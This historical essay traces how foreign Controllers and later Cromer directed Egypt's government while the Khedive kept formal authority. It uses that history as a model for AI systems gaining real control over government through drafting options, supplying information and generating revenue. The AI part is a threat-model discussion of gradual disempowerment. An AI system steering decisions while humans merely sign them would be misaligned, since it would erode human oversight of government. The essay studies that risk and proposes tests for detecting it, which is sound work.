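# Nominal sovereignty in Egypt and the Ottoman Empire as a model for human authority over AI-run government

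## What does it mean to have the right to decide without control over the decision?

A ruler or state has nominal sovereignty when it keeps the recognised right to decide but has lost most control over the decisions. Egypt in 1880 is a well-documented case. Its hereditary ruler, the Khedive Tewfik, signed every decree and governed through a council of Egyptian ministers. Two foreigners, the Englishman Evelyn Baring (later Lord Cromer) and a Frenchman named de Blignières, also sat in the council and could speak but not vote. But the 1880 budget was based on their figures. They put the year's revenue at £8,562,000 and set aside just under half of it for Egypt's foreign creditors.

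That spring Tewfik signed a decree creating a commission to settle the whole debt. The American consul-general in Cairo sent a translation to Washington in *Mr. Farman to Mr. Evarts*. Five European governments were to name seven of the commissioners, and Egypt was to name one delegate. The commission would write a law dividing Egypt's resources between the government and its creditors. In Article 5 Tewfik promised that this law, which nobody had begun to draft, would be "clothed with Our sanction" and would bind everyone without appeal. He signed the law when it reached him in July.

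The Khedive kept his power to sign throughout this procedure, and the law required his signature, but he no longer had much influence over what he signed.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), supplied the usual names for the right to decide and control over the decision, which were separated in Cairo. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision, while real authority is effective control over its content, whoever signs it. The paper is mostly about firms, where shareholders have limited control over the board and top executives often approve whatever the divisions below them propose. Its one political example is a country's president, who has real control over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

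Some gap between the right to decide and control over the decision is ordinary, and a head of government can sign papers that other people wrote without being a figurehead. The gap matters when the person with the right to decide cannot take control even when he wants to. This can happen in at least two ways. In the case Aghion and Tirole model, a superior who knows too little about a proposal approves it for fear of picking something worse. In the second, he knows what he wants, but other people have arranged for a refusal to have consequences he cannot bear.

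Tewfik's father, Ismail, ran into the second. In 1878 he took an English and a French minister into his cabinet. He could still dismiss them, but under an agreement discussed in the House of Commons on 5 May 1879 and recorded in Hansard, doing so without the consent of London and Paris would automatically revive an earlier system of foreign control over his finances. Ismail dismissed them in April 1879. The Foreign Office minister told the Commons that the Egyptian government had revived the control, and that the two men chosen to run it, including Baring, had refused to act. In June the sultan, under pressure from the European powers, deposed Ismail and put Tewfik in his place. Ismail had a legal right to dismiss the ministers, but he could use it only to exchange one form of foreign supervision for another, or to lose the throne.

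Formal authority is much easier to observe than real authority. Anyone can find it in a constitution or a decree, whereas real authority shows only when the holder of the right wants something other than what his advisers propose. If he agrees with them, an outsider cannot easily tell whether he is in charge. Tewfik is a hard case for this reason. Country Studies' *The Occupiers*, a history from the US Library of Congress, notes that he supported the British invasion of his own country in 1882 because it saved him from being overthrown. He was probably partly a captive of the British and partly a willing partner. The political scientist Krasner argues in *Sovereignty* that rulers have generally cared more about staying in power than about abstract principles of statehood. Such a ruler will willingly give up control to keep his throne, so even his sincere consent tells us little about how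 much control he has left.

Krasner also distinguishes two meanings of "sovereignty". International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent state. Westphalian sovereignty is a state's right to exclude outside authority from its territory. A state can keep the first while giving up much of the second. The Ottoman Empire after 1881 is a clear example, since it remained a recognised power while an agency of its creditors collected taxes on its territory. Egypt is a less clear example because it had never been fully independent.

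The word "most" in the definition of nominal sovereignty matters because real authority can be divided among several people. On 22 November 1879, *The Spectator* wrote that the terms of Baring's appointment conceded "ultimate sovereignty" to him and his French colleague. In the same paragraph, it added that the two men could do nothing for the peasantry, since only direct orders to public servants could reach the villages and the terms forbade such orders. *The Last Khedive but the First to Decolonise* (2024) calls Lord Cromer "no less sovereign than the Khedive", which is a weaker claim than that the Khedive had become powerless. It treats finance, the military bureaucracy and the religious endowments as areas where Egyptian sovereignty was still contested up to 1914. These disputes suggest that the Khedive kept some real authority, since without any he would have had little means of contesting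 them.

### How Egypt and the Ottoman Empire got there

Egypt was legally part of the Ottoman Empire throughout this period. Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer, took control of the province early in the nineteenth century, and his descendants governed it as vassals who paid tribute to the sultan in Constantinople. Ismail, who came to power in 1863, spent heavily in Constantinople to widen his rights, and in 1867 he obtained the title of Khedive. The American consul Beardsley reported in *Mr. Beardsley to Mr. Fish* that in September 1872 the sultan allowed Egypt to contract foreign loans without first asking the Ottoman government. A further grant in June 1873 gave the Khedive "full and unlimited authority to make all internal laws", according to a dispatch of the time in the collection of the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

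Ismail's formal authority was then at its height, but he was less than three years from default. Egypt had been borrowing in Europe since the 1860s to pay for railways, sugar refineries and much else. People already disagreed about how much Ismail's own spending was to blame. In August 1880 Farman complained that Europeans had mostly believed that the debt came from palaces and personal extravagance and that the country was rich enough to pay it. He forwarded a newspaper article that he thought came closer to one of the main causes.

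The Ottoman government defaulted first, in 1875. More than half of its revenue was by then committed to debt, and The Globalist describes the choice it faced: it could refuse any further compromise of its domestic autonomy, but only by losing access to the international capital markets. Egypt suspended payment in April 1876. The arrangements that followed were these:

- May 1876: Ismail creates the Caisse de la Dette, a commission of creditors' representatives, to receive the Egyptian revenues pledged to the debt.
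- November 1876: the Dual Control begins, with one British and one French Controller-General supervising Egypt's finances.
- 1878: an Englishman takes charge of the finance ministry and a Frenchman of public works.
- 1879: Ismail dismisses the European ministers, and the sultan deposes him. Under Tewfik the Dual Control returns, with Baring and de Blignières as Controllers.
- July 1880: Tewfik signs the Law of Liquidation, which puts the total debt at about £98.4 million.
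- 1881: the sultan issues the Decree of Muharrem, which founds the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (OPDA), a bondholders' agency that collects certain taxes and pays them to the creditors.
- 1882: after army officers and their allies gain control of the Egyptian government, Britain invades and occupies the country.
- 1883: the Dual Control ends, and Baring returns as British consul-general. He and two successors direct Egypt by "advising" a Khedive and ministers who stay in office, an arrangement known as the veiled protectorate.
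- 1914: at war with the Ottoman Empire, Britain declares an open protectorate and deposes the last Khedive, Abbas Hilmi II.

The sultan accepted a council of private bondholders partly to keep European governments from putting their own officials in charge of his finances, as they had discussed. In Egypt, such officials did take charge of the ruler's finances, and soldiers followed.

Egypt's ruler lost some formal authority as well as real control. When Tewfik succeeded his father in 1879, the sultan's new grant capped the Egyptian army at 18,000 men in peacetime and withdrew the right to contract loans. Tewfik also accepted Controllers whom only their own governments could dismiss. A lawyer who compared the grants of 1873 and 1879 could have learned about the new limits on the army and borrowing, but not who drew up the budget.

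Members of the Egyptian assembly saw at the time that authority was shifting to the Council of Ministers. In March 1879, while the European ministers were pressing for Egypt to declare itself bankrupt, the assembly refused an order to dissolve and sent Ismail a manifesto protesting, according to Country Studies, that the Council was usurping its power. But the delegates had no way to stop the shift that did not end in foreign intervention.

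### The question about AI

AI may in time do most of the analysis, drafting and execution in some public functions, while humans keep the right to approve. Could a parliament or cabinet keep its votes, vetoes and signatures while AI systems supply its options, information and revenue, and would its members still control what they approve? This question does not assume that an AI system seizes power or acquires any legal right, and statutes would still need a majority vote and orders a minister's approval.

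In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future that could arise without anyone planning it, in which humans would "nominally maintain sovereignty" while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. They also expect that taxes on AI-produced output could replace much of what states now raise from their citizens' work.

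Real authority can move through three channels (options, information and revenue) while formal authority stays where it is. The Egyptian decree of 1880 contains all three.

The commission controlled the options because it wrote the law, and Tewfik's role was to approve whatever it wrote. An AI system would have similar control if it drafted a bill or reduced a thousand possible budgets to the four that a cabinet discusses. The ministers might debate those four carefully and never learn of another they would have preferred.

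Article 3 required the two Controllers to supply the commission with documents and explanations, and the commission had to send its observations to the Khedive and his ministers through them. In a modern government, the equivalent information is forecasts, cost estimates and reports on whether a policy is working. A minister who receives all of these from one AI system can reject its advice, but only on the basis of facts that the system selected.

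The third channel is revenue. In Egypt and the Ottoman Empire, creditors had first legal claim on certain taxes, known as assigned revenues, before the government could spend them, and they placed their own people where the money was collected. A state that lived largely on taxes from AI-produced output would also depend on its source of income, though this would not require a pledge or a foreign collector. In both cases, a government thinks hard before offending whoever it relies on to pay its officials.

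The channels also reinforce one another. Article 2 told the commission to reserve for the Egyptian government the sums "indispensable" to the regular working of public services, with the assent of the ministers and the Controllers. This protected the government, but someone had to work out how much was indispensable, and the Controllers supplied much of the evidence. Their influence over the figures gave them influence over how much money the government had left, and a government short of money has fewer options.

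Egypt's bankrupt nineteenth-century monarchy is relevant to AI mainly because it shows how outsiders can control a government's most important decisions even when its formal rights are complete and exercised in the proper form. The surviving decrees let readers trace step by step how this worked. These mechanisms suggest tests for a present-day government. Can a minister get a second estimate from someone who does not depend on the first? If the legislature rejects a proposal, what happens immediately afterwards, and who settled that in advance? Has anyone recently refused the system's advice and got a different outcome?

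The comparison cannot show how likely any of this is. Egypt and the Ottoman Empire are of interest here because control did move to outsiders, so they cannot be used to estimate how often governments that rely on outside expertise lose control, and two cases would be too few anyway. The two cases also led to different outcomes. *Political Control and Military Conquest*, a chapter on Egypt in a book about foreign financial control, treats the country as an exception among the book's cases because creditors' control there was a prelude to de facto colonisation.

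## How did two foreign controllers without a vote direct Egypt's finances?

The Dual Control of 1879 was the fourth arrangement in under four years that Egypt's creditors and their governments had used to try to secure payment. Just before it, Europeans had sat in the cabinet and run departments themselves, until a riot weakened the ministry and Ismail dismissed them. The two Controllers who followed had less formal power than those ministers, yet within about ten weeks the government they advised had adopted their budget, stopped paying the full interest on its debt and abolished about two dozen taxes.

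### From the Caisse to a European cabinet

The Caisse de la Dette, created in May 1876, only received the pledged revenues and passed them on to the bondholders. Its foreign commissioners had no say over the rest of the government, which limited what they could do for the creditors. A ruler short of cash could keep up his debt payments for a while by collecting next year's taxes early or not paying his employees, but both left him worse off the following year.

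A decree of 18 November 1876 fixed the interest on the Unified Debt, the main consolidated loan, at 6 per cent. It also created two posts of Controller-General, one held by an Englishman for receipts and the other by a Frenchman for expenditure. Egypt kept the right to dismiss them.

Egypt was still short of money. In 1878 a Commission of Inquiry under Charles Rivers Wilson, a British official, began to work out what the country earned and owed. Cherif Pasha, the minister of foreign affairs and justice, refused to be examined by it in person. He had some reason to refuse, since a body that could question ministers and inspect their accounts had power over them, whatever its legal standing.

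In August 1878 Ismail gave way to his creditors and appointed a cabinet with Rivers Wilson at finance and de Blignières at public works. Baron Alphonse de Rothschild, head of his family bank's Paris house, still insisted on "some countenance and support" from the French and British governments if his family was to help with Egypt's finances. His demand was reported in a despatch from the British ambassador in Paris, which The Gazette printed that November. The Rothschilds did lend, and the decree of 1880 that Farman sent to Washington let the commissioners rearrange Egypt's other debts but did not allow them to change the terms of the Rothschild loan.

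The European ministers had to find savings quickly, and they found some by putting many Egyptian officers on half pay, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dual Control*. Baron de Malortie's *Egypt* (1883) gives the fullest account of the effects. Malortie, a former soldier who knew most of the people involved, sympathized with the officers even though he wanted a British protectorate. He wrote that about 2,500 of them had lost their living, many with long arrears of pay. De Blignières told him of a man owed 22 months' salary who asked for an advance of £2 to bury his child. The authorities sent the man to the White Nile for addressing the minister in person.

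On 18 February 1879 about 400 officers besieged Rivers Wilson and the prime minister, Nubar Pasha, at the finance ministry. Ismail went there, and an eyewitness told de Malortie that the crowd fell silent at once. The British consul-general reported the next day that the troops would not have moved against the rioters without Ismail's personal order. Some suspected that Ismail had arranged the riot. De Malortie doubts it, because the officers who later took power hated Ismail and would have exposed him.

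Either way, the riot showed that soldiers obeyed the Khedive and not his finance minister. *Dual Control* dates the end of the European cabinet to about this point, six months after it began, although the two Europeans held their posts until Ismail dismissed them in April. An Egyptian ministry replaced them and adopted its own plan for paying off the debt. The Commission of Inquiry set out a rival plan in a report dated 8 April, which found that Egypt could not meet all its obligations at once and that creditors would have to accept a settlement binding on all of them.

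Britain and France went through Constantinople to have the Khedive removed. Only the sultan had the legal right to depose a Khedive, and in June he did so by his own order. The historical note to *Loi organique d'Égypte* (2025), a French edition of Egypt's later constitutional law, describes the two powers as having imposed the change on him. An American dispatch in the Office of the Historian's collection likewise attributes the deposition to "the great European powers". The sultan used his formal authority over the Egyptian throne to carry out a decision other governments had made. Tewfik, whom he made Khedive, would soon issue decrees in much the same way.

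The European ministers had three weaknesses: they signed unpopular orders, so everyone knew whom to blame; the Khedive could dismiss them; and they had no soldiers of their own. Under the new Control, the Europeans no longer signed the orders, and the Khedive could no longer dismiss them. They still had no soldiers, and the Egyptian army later brought the Control down.

### The decree of November 1879

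Soon after Tewfik's accession, Cherif, who was back in office, wrote to the British and French representatives in Cairo that he hoped any new Controllers would only investigate and verify, without administrative or executive powers. The two governments consulted Baring and de Blignières, who both agreed with Cherif. Baring wrote long afterwards that direct government by Europeans had not suited the circumstances. He and his colleague preferred general powers of inspection, "trusting to the exercise of personal influence to do the rest".

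Cherif therefore got Controllers without executive powers, as he had asked. He presumably hoped they would stay out of the government's decisions, but the Controllers had concluded that they could influence those decisions anyway.

The decree is dated 15 November 1879, according to *Loi organique d'Égypte*. Two days earlier, de Malortie notes, the two men had described their own duties in a report to the Khedive. They disclaimed any direct interference in the administration. They also claimed a duty to point out to his ministers the measures required by the common interest of the country and its creditors, as if that interest were always the same. The Spectator summarised the decree's seven clauses a week later:

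1. The Controllers may demand any information from any official.
2. Only their own governments may remove them.
3. They may not themselves direct the public service.
4. They may attend every cabinet council and speak there.
5. They may join the commissioners of the debt in taking "such measures as they deem fit".
6. They may publish what they like in the official journal.
7. They may appoint and dismiss "all officials they require".

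In the last clause, "officials they require" probably means the Controllers' own staff, the clerks and inspectors they needed for their inquiries. A power to appoint and dismiss any official in Egypt would leave little meaning in the third clause's ban on directing the public service, and it would be hard to reconcile with Baring's account, in which the Controllers could only make suggestions. The narrower reading makes Baring and The Spectator consistent, but it is an inference from a newspaper's summary, and the original wording could contradict it. In practice the Controllers probably influenced appointments outside their own office too. De Malortie describes French residents pestering de Blignières for posts and concessions, and remarks that he had to either use this patronage himself or leave it to the French consul-general.

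The lack of a vote did not weaken the Controllers much, because ministers who stood together would have outvoted them anyway. Baring and de Blignières had other advantages in the council. No minister could dismiss them. They could see any account they asked for, and a minister who disagreed with their figures often had none of his own. They could also publish their views in the official journal, so a ministry that rejected their advice might have to explain itself to creditors across Europe.

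Gladstone, who was prime minister by 1882, thought the decisive change was that Egypt could no longer dismiss its Controllers. He told the Commons that July that employing them did not necessarily involve foreign interference while Egypt had that right. By taking it away in 1879, he argued, the previous government had brought foreign intervention "into the heart of the country". Gladstone had a party interest in this argument, since he was blaming his Conservative predecessors for a crisis that had broken out under him. Baring held Gladstone's government mainly responsible for the occupation, but granted that the argument had some force. The 1878 agreement had already attached adverse consequences to dismissing the European ministers, and the 1879 decree barred Egypt from dismissing a Controller without the consent of London or Paris.

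The Spectator called these powers "really equivalent to direction". The two Controllers, Baring and de Blignières, did not quarrel, although the magazine had predicted that they almost certainly would. Under the earlier arrangements the Englishman had held the stronger post, first in charge of receipts and then of the finance ministry, and the French had resented it. Various people now proposed dividing the work, for example by giving one man Upper Egypt and the other Lower Egypt, but Baring and de Blignières left the question open and did everything together.

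The Controllers had to be more careful with the prime minister, Riaz Pasha. Baring considered him honest and well-meaning but out of his depth in finance, and thought he disliked European help in any form. The Controllers concluded that they would have to "pull the strings behind the scenes" and be seen as little as possible. Riaz could accept a good deal of foreign guidance if the decisions went out under his own name.

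### The budget of 1880

The Controllers' influence began before the date of their decree. In the autumn of 1879, while both men were still in Paris, the Egyptian government found that it could not pay the tribute it owed the sultan or the half-yearly interest on the Unified Debt. It telegraphed them to ask whether it should borrow. They told it not to borrow, but to pay its own employees first and then the tribute when it had the money. They also said it should on no account collect taxes in advance to pay the bondholders, who would have to share whatever the pledged revenues had brought in.

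The Controllers published this advice, and the government took it. On 1 November £1,989,000 fell due on the Unified Debt, but the commissioners of the Caisse had only £1,147,000. Bondholders received interest at 4 per cent, although the legal rate was still 6. The ministers had been afraid to commit an act of insolvency on their own responsibility, and the Controllers' letter let them share the blame.

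Once in Cairo, the Controllers took up the larger settlement. The European governments could not agree on a commission to settle Egypt's debts, and in the meantime neither the creditors nor the country knew what Egypt would have to pay. The Controllers recommended that Egypt prepare its own scheme, which the government could submit to a commission if one met or put into effect if none did. This gave Egypt a better fallback if negotiations failed. Previously, failure would have left the legal rate at 6 per cent, with no money to pay it. The recommendation also made the Controllers in effect the agenda setters, choosing the proposals that others would accept or reject.

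Their report reached the Khedive on 1 January 1880. Earlier attempts to settle Egypt's finances had failed, they told him, because they were too optimistic. The Commission of Inquiry had put the yearly revenue at £9,067,000, and they lowered this to £8,562,000. The budget then divided as follows:

| Budget for 1880 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated revenue | £8,562,000 |
| Tribute and administration | £4,323,000 |
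| Left for creditors | £4,239,000 |

The amount left for the creditors depended heavily on the revenue estimate. With the same sum set aside for tribute and administration, the Commission's estimate would have left them £4,744,000. The Controllers estimated revenue at £505,000 less, which cut what the creditors could expect by more than a tenth before anyone had discussed a rate of interest. An Egyptian minister could object, but he would have needed another estimate that the creditors would believe.

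The Commission had recommended an interest rate of 5 per cent, but the Controllers recommended a guaranteed 4. They also told the creditors not to hold out "the least hope" of receiving the £1,084,000 they were owed in back interest. The price of Unified stock rose from 51 to 56 when the proposals came out. Investors had evidently come to expect about 4 per cent, and they seem to have preferred a promise Egypt could keep to a larger one it had already broken. The Law of Liquidation adopted the 4 per cent rate that July.

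The government changed its taxes in the same weeks, mostly as the Commission of Inquiry had proposed. On 17 January it abolished the poll tax, which had brought in £205,000 a year. On the 18th it added £E150,000 a year to the tax on *ouchouri* land, a lightly taxed class of holdings. It abolished 24 petty taxes, freed farm workers from a tax on occupations and ended market and weighing dues in the villages. It also changed the salt tax, which was based on a fixed consumption of salt per person and which the authorities divided among villagers using population counts that were years out of date.

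Baring thought the most useful reform was to give each taxpayer an extract from a village register showing what he owed and when. This presumably made villagers harder to cheat. The government also moved the payment dates to suit the farming year, and stopped collecting land tax in crops in the parts of Upper Egypt where it still did so.

These measures undercut The Spectator's claim that the Controllers could do nothing for the peasantry. The Controllers could not give orders to public servants, but they could advise the ministers, who could. Within two months of the decree, the ban on executive power had done little to limit what the two men could change, as long as the ministers listened to them.

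### Did the Controllers protect Egypt from its creditors?

Baring described the Controllers as a buffer between the Egyptian government and its creditors. He thought they were needed because the ministers lacked the strength and knowledge to resist European pressure well. His account defends his own conduct and was written when he was famous for ruling Egypt, but the record partly supports it. The Controllers put salaries ahead of interest, proposed a lower rate than the Commission of Inquiry and refused to revive the arrears.

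The Controllers also stayed off the Commission of Liquidation, which drew up the final settlement, so that they could speak for Egypt before it. Egypt needed an advocate because four of the seven foreign commissioners were the commissioners of the Caisse, and the president was Rivers Wilson, whom Ismail had dismissed the year before. The commission needed the Controllers' assent when it decided how much to reserve for the Egyptian government. *Dual Control* even credits Baring and de Blignières with drawing up what became the Law of Liquidation. Formally, the commission drew it up, but the Controllers' January scheme had already proposed its central term, the rate of interest.

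Critics at the time thought the Controllers served Egypt's foreign creditors. The Spectator assumed that they held their powers in the bondholders' interest. Its *The Government's Egyptian Bondage* attacked the British government for taking up the cause of these creditors, who "should have looked out for themselves". The best-known critic was Wilfrid Blunt, an English poet who supported the Egyptian nationalists. His *Secret History of the English Occupation of Egypt* (1907) so angered Edward Malet, Britain's consul-general in Cairo during these years, that Malet continued with his own memoir.

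The lower interest rate suited both sides, so it does not settle the dispute. Egypt paid less, and the price of the bondholders' stock rose by about a tenth. Cases where Egyptians and Europeans wanted different things are a better test.

Europeans who owned houses in Egypt did not pay the house tax, while Egyptians paid it at 12 per cent. According to *La Question égyptienne*, a French work of 1881 that De Malortie quotes, Egyptians thought the Control could and should have balanced the budget by making European owners pay their share. Britain had agreed to the change, but France kept raising difficulties. De Malortie doubts that it would have brought in much money, since no one could have collected more than 5 per cent from the Europeans, and the rate for Egyptians would then have had to fall to match. But he thinks it would have greatly improved the government's standing, and Egyptian householders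 would have paid less tax.

The Controllers could also do little about the pay of Europeans in Egyptian service, for which de Malortie accepts a figure of £378,000 a year. By his own figures, the whole Egyptian army of nearly 13,000 men cost almost as much in 1880, about £E360,000. He defends the Europeans at length, pointing out that most earned no more than £10 a month and that some saved the state far more than they cost. But even he wanted fewer sinecures, and he says that France and other powers refused to accept cuts. In both cases the obstacle was a European government, and the Controllers' own positions depended on European governments.

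A further difficulty for Baring's argument is that Egypt's ministers were weak partly because Britain and France had weakened them. In April 1879 an Egyptian cabinet drew up its own plan for the debt, and by the end of June the two powers had brought about the removal of the ruler who appointed it. The Controllers may well have got better terms for Tewfik's ministers than they could have got alone, but some of the pressure they were protecting the ministers from came from Britain and France, which had appointed the Controllers.

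De Malortie makes a stronger claim than Blunt's side needed. He repeats a French magazine's description of the Control as a diplomatic fiction, and argues that the Khedive and his ministers did not deserve blame for their mistakes because they had "no liberty of action." Events in the spring of 1881 suggest that he exaggerates how little freedom they had.

### The Chamber claims half of the budget

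On 1 February 1881 soldiers freed three colonels whom the war minister had lured to his ministry and arrested. They then marched to the palace and forced Tewfik to dismiss the minister. Ahmed Arabi, also written Urabi, led the colonels. On 20 April the Council of Ministers considered a decree to raise military pay, which would cost £50,000 to £60,000 a year. The Controllers warned the ministers that army discipline no longer existed and that the officers might demand more money the next day. The ministers approved the increase anyway.

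The Controllers still had their seats, their access to information and their immunity from dismissal. But the ministers now had more reason to fear the colonels than the creditors, so the colonels' demands outweighed the Controllers' advice about solvency. The same weakness had brought down the European cabinet two years earlier.

In September Arabi's regiments surrounded the palace and demanded a new ministry, a constitution and a larger army. Tewfik gave way again. Cherif agreed to become prime minister after the notables asked him to and the army promised to obey him. A Chamber of Notables met on 26 December.

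The Chamber succeeded an assembly that Ismail had set up in 1866. Country Studies describes the assembly as having no legislative power and as a way for Ismail to show that the country's notables supported his taxes and loans. In January 1882 the new Chamber claimed the right to vote on the half of the budget that was not pledged to the debt. The creditors' half would stay as the Law of Liquidation had left it.

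The claim therefore did not directly affect bondholders' interest payments, but the Controllers still objected. They stood to lose influence over spending, because the decree of 1879 gave them a voice in the Council of Ministers but not in the Chamber. Everything they had done in 1880 depended on ministers preparing the budget with the Controllers present. If deputies voted on the spending, the Controllers could still send the deputies figures, but the ministers they advised could no longer commit the government. The unpledged half also paid for the army, which wanted more money, and for much of the civil service, including its European employees. By then Auckland Colvin had replaced Baring, and on 6 February Colvin and de Blignières reported that the authority of the Khedive and his ministers was growing weaker every day.

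The two governments supported their Controllers. *Loi organique d'Égypte* quotes a despatch of 17 January in which Léon Gambetta, the French prime minister, called the Chamber's claims on the budget "inadmissible". The Chamber would not drop the claims, which neither government would accept, and Cherif's ministry fell at the beginning of February. A new ministry, with Arabi as minister of war, took office on the 4th and three days later issued an organic law that met some of the Chamber's demands.

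On 9 February a member told the UK Parliament that, according to the newspapers, the new law transferred the preparation and control of the budget to the Chamber. He said the decrees of 1876 and 1879 had placed both with the Council of Ministers and the Controllers. The decree of 1879 had given the Controllers no vote on any part of the budget, but after two years of practice it was reasonable to describe them as sharing power over it with the ministers.

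Malet gave Britain's legal answer in a despatch of 13 February. He argued that the decree that set up the Control was in the nature of an "International engagement", which Egypt could change only with the consent of Britain and France. The decree was formally Egyptian law, and the Khedive had issued it himself with the advice of his own ministers. On Malet's view, neither the Khedive nor an assembly of his subjects who objected to it could now repeal it without that consent. This protection from repeal was probably the Control's most important power, and it appears in none of the seven clauses as The Spectator reported them.

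Britain soon abandoned the principle. In January 1883, with British troops in Egypt, it advised the Khedive to abolish the Control, and he did. A member of the UK Parliament then asked whether France had agreed to this and to Colvin's new post as financial adviser. The minister began his answer by noting that the Control had still been "in undisputed existence" when Malet wrote.

Gladstone denied in the UK Parliament that his government had taken any action to stop the Chamber from voting on its budget. That is true if withholding consent does not count as action. But the deputies had been told that they needed Britain's consent and would not get it, and Malet had already predicted the consequences.

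On 11 July 1882 the British fleet bombarded Alexandria. An army followed, and its commander proclaimed that its only purpose was to restore the Khedive's authority.

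## How did Cromer govern Egypt while the Khedive reigned?

Baring, who became Lord Cromer, directed the Egyptian government as British consul-general from September 1883 until 1907. He held no Egyptian office, and in law he was one of several foreign diplomats. But London had instructed him that ministers who rejected British advice had to be removed from office. British officials in the ministries gave that advice, and the British army had kept a garrison in Egypt since 1882.

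### The legal position after 1882

*Modern Egypt* (Cromer, 1908) lists the conditions that the sultan, still Egypt's legal overlord, attached to the Khedive's title in 1892. Egyptians were Ottoman subjects. The Khedive levied taxes and issued coins in the sultan's name. He could not make political treaties, and he needed the sultan's permission to build an armoured warship.

Other governments' treaty rights hampered the British as much as the Khedive. Under the Capitulations, old treaties that gave Europeans in the Ottoman Empire their own courts and other privileges, many Egyptian laws applied to foreigners only if their governments agreed. Lord Salisbury, later prime minister, compared this to the old Polish parliament, where one member could block any law, but said Egypt lacked "the resource of cutting off the dissentient's head".

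Britain described its role in Egypt modestly. On 3 January 1883 Lord Granville, the foreign secretary, told the other powers that Britain wanted to withdraw its troops as soon as conditions there allowed. Until then, he wrote, Britain had "the duty of giving advice".

Arabi's trial had already shown how far such advice could go. The British handed their prisoner to the Khedive, who was not to act against him without their consent. Lord Dufferin, a British diplomat on a special mission to Cairo, settled the outcome beforehand. Arabi would plead guilty to rebellion, and the court would sentence him to death, but the sentence would immediately be commuted to exile. He left for Ceylon in December 1882. Cromer calls the Khedive's part in this a fiction and thinks Britain should have exiled Arabi openly and at once.

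London had asked Dufferin for a plan that would reform the whole administration and also let the troops leave soon. Cromer thought this impossible and suspected that Dufferin did too. In his report, Dufferin called European officials "absolutely necessary" in several departments for some time to come. He wrote that if Britain had governed Egypt as it did India's subject states, a British Resident would have "quickly bent everything to his will". He rejected this method because it would have ended Egypt's domestic independence and because British opinion was against it. He proposed European officials to help run the departments and new representative bodies to comment on their work.

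### Granville's instruction of 4 January 1884

The plan did not settle what would happen if the ministers refused the advice. The question came up within months over the Sudan, an Egyptian territory where a religious leader known as the Mahdi was leading a revolt. In November 1883 news reached Cairo that his followers had destroyed an Egyptian army under a British officer, General Hicks. Baring asked London for a policy. Granville replied that Britain would send no troops and that Baring should recommend withdrawal from the Sudan, but only "if consulted".

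Cherif, who was prime minister again, wanted to hold Khartoum with the help of Turkish soldiers. Britain would allow this only if the sultan paid for them, a condition Cromer calls practically prohibitive. On 22 December Cherif refused in writing to give up territory he thought necessary to Egypt's security and even its existence. Baring told London that no argument would move the ministry. He wrote that Britain would have to insist and the Khedive would have to find other ministers, and that if no Egyptian would serve, Britain might have to appoint Englishmen for a time.

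Granville replied on 4 January 1884 with two telegrams. In one, he told Baring to inform Cherif that Egypt should evacuate Khartoum and the interior of the Sudan. In the other, a confidential telegram for use if Cherif refused, he wrote that it was essential for Egypt to follow British advice on important questions affecting its administration and safety "as long as the provisional occupation continues", and that "Ministers and Governors must carry out this advice or forfeit their offices." He thought English ministers would be "most objectionable", but had no doubt that Baring could find Egyptians to "execute the Khedive's orders under English advice".

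The instruction kept every Egyptian office. Egyptian officials would still sign the documents, and the Khedive would still issue the orders. It did not define what counted as an "important question", so the British could decide case by case when it applied. It would stay in force until Britain chose to end the occupation.

Baring used it at once, and on 7 January Cherif resigned. Resigning was probably the strongest move he had left, because if nobody else would form a ministry, Britain would have to take him back on his own terms or govern openly, which it did not want to do. Riaz declined to form one, and Baring heard a rumour that everybody else would too. Baring let it be known that if no ministry could be formed, he would take over the government himself and telegraph for instructions. Tewfik gave way that night. He told Baring that he "accepted cordially" the abandonment of the Sudan,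 and Nubar agreed to take office.

The outcome depended on whether any Egyptian politician would serve. Baring could replace one prime minister, but he would have had far more trouble if every qualified politician had refused the post. Nubar accepted, so nobody found out whether Baring would have carried out his threat or whether London would have backed him.

Cherif may have been wrong about Khartoum. The senior British officers in Cairo agreed that Egypt could not hold it alone, and Baring doubted that Cherif himself believed it could. The episode is good evidence that ministers could not refuse British advice and stay in office, but it hardly shows that the advice harmed Egypt.

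### Advisers, under-secretaries and soldiers

Most business did not need a threat, because British officials worked inside the ministries. The most important was the Financial Adviser, who replaced the two Controllers. Cromer describes him as having no executive functions and no precisely defined duties, although the usual summary is that Egypt could take no financial decision without his agreement. He attended the Council of Ministers, where he could guide ministers on matters well beyond finance and keep the consul-general informed. As an Egyptian official, he could also give advice in his own name that ministers might have resented from a British diplomat.

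The two descriptions are compatible if the Adviser's veto came from Granville's instruction and not from the post of Adviser. Cromer writes that no special system existed to make ministers accept advice, but that if they rejected it systematically, the British government would probably find a way to make its displeasure felt.

British officials spread through the government gradually. In 1883 Colin Scott-Moncrieff became under-secretary for public works and brought engineers from India to improve the canals. An Englishman commanded the police until 1894, when an Adviser to the Interior ministry replaced him. The Education ministry had no English Adviser until 1906.

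An Egyptian minister could still win a dispute with the British, as Nubar did over the justice ministry. Raymond West, a judge from India, spent months on a long plan for new courts. Nubar disagreed with it, and in 1885 West went back to India. Cromer did not press for a British successor because he had more urgent quarrels. For the next five years or so, Egyptians ran the ministry. Provincial governors meanwhile used special commissions against brigandage to imprison 700 or 800 people, often on poor evidence, and witnesses were tortured. An English official examined 126 of the cases and found no defence witnesses. The scandal helped the British get an English Judicial Adviser appointed. Riaz, by then prime minister, resigned soon afterwards, partly because he disliked the appointment.

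Cromer tells this story to show that Egyptians could not run the courts alone. But it also shows that Egyptians ran the courts for years against British preferences, because Cromer could not take on every issue at once.

The army's British commander, known as the Sirdar, had the formal right to give orders and could expect his officers, most of the senior ones British, to carry them out. Cromer remarks that the Sirdar's real and nominal positions matched, unlike those of the civilian officials.

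Cromer also compares Egypt with Tunis, a French protectorate. There the French Resident-General presided over the council of ministers and countersigned every law, and a French Secretary-General handled all the government's letters. Cromer had a motive for stressing the contrast, since it made British rule look light. Still, an Egyptian minister could draft a letter or discuss a decree without first showing it to a British official, so he could do more before Cromer found out.

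### What the new assemblies could do

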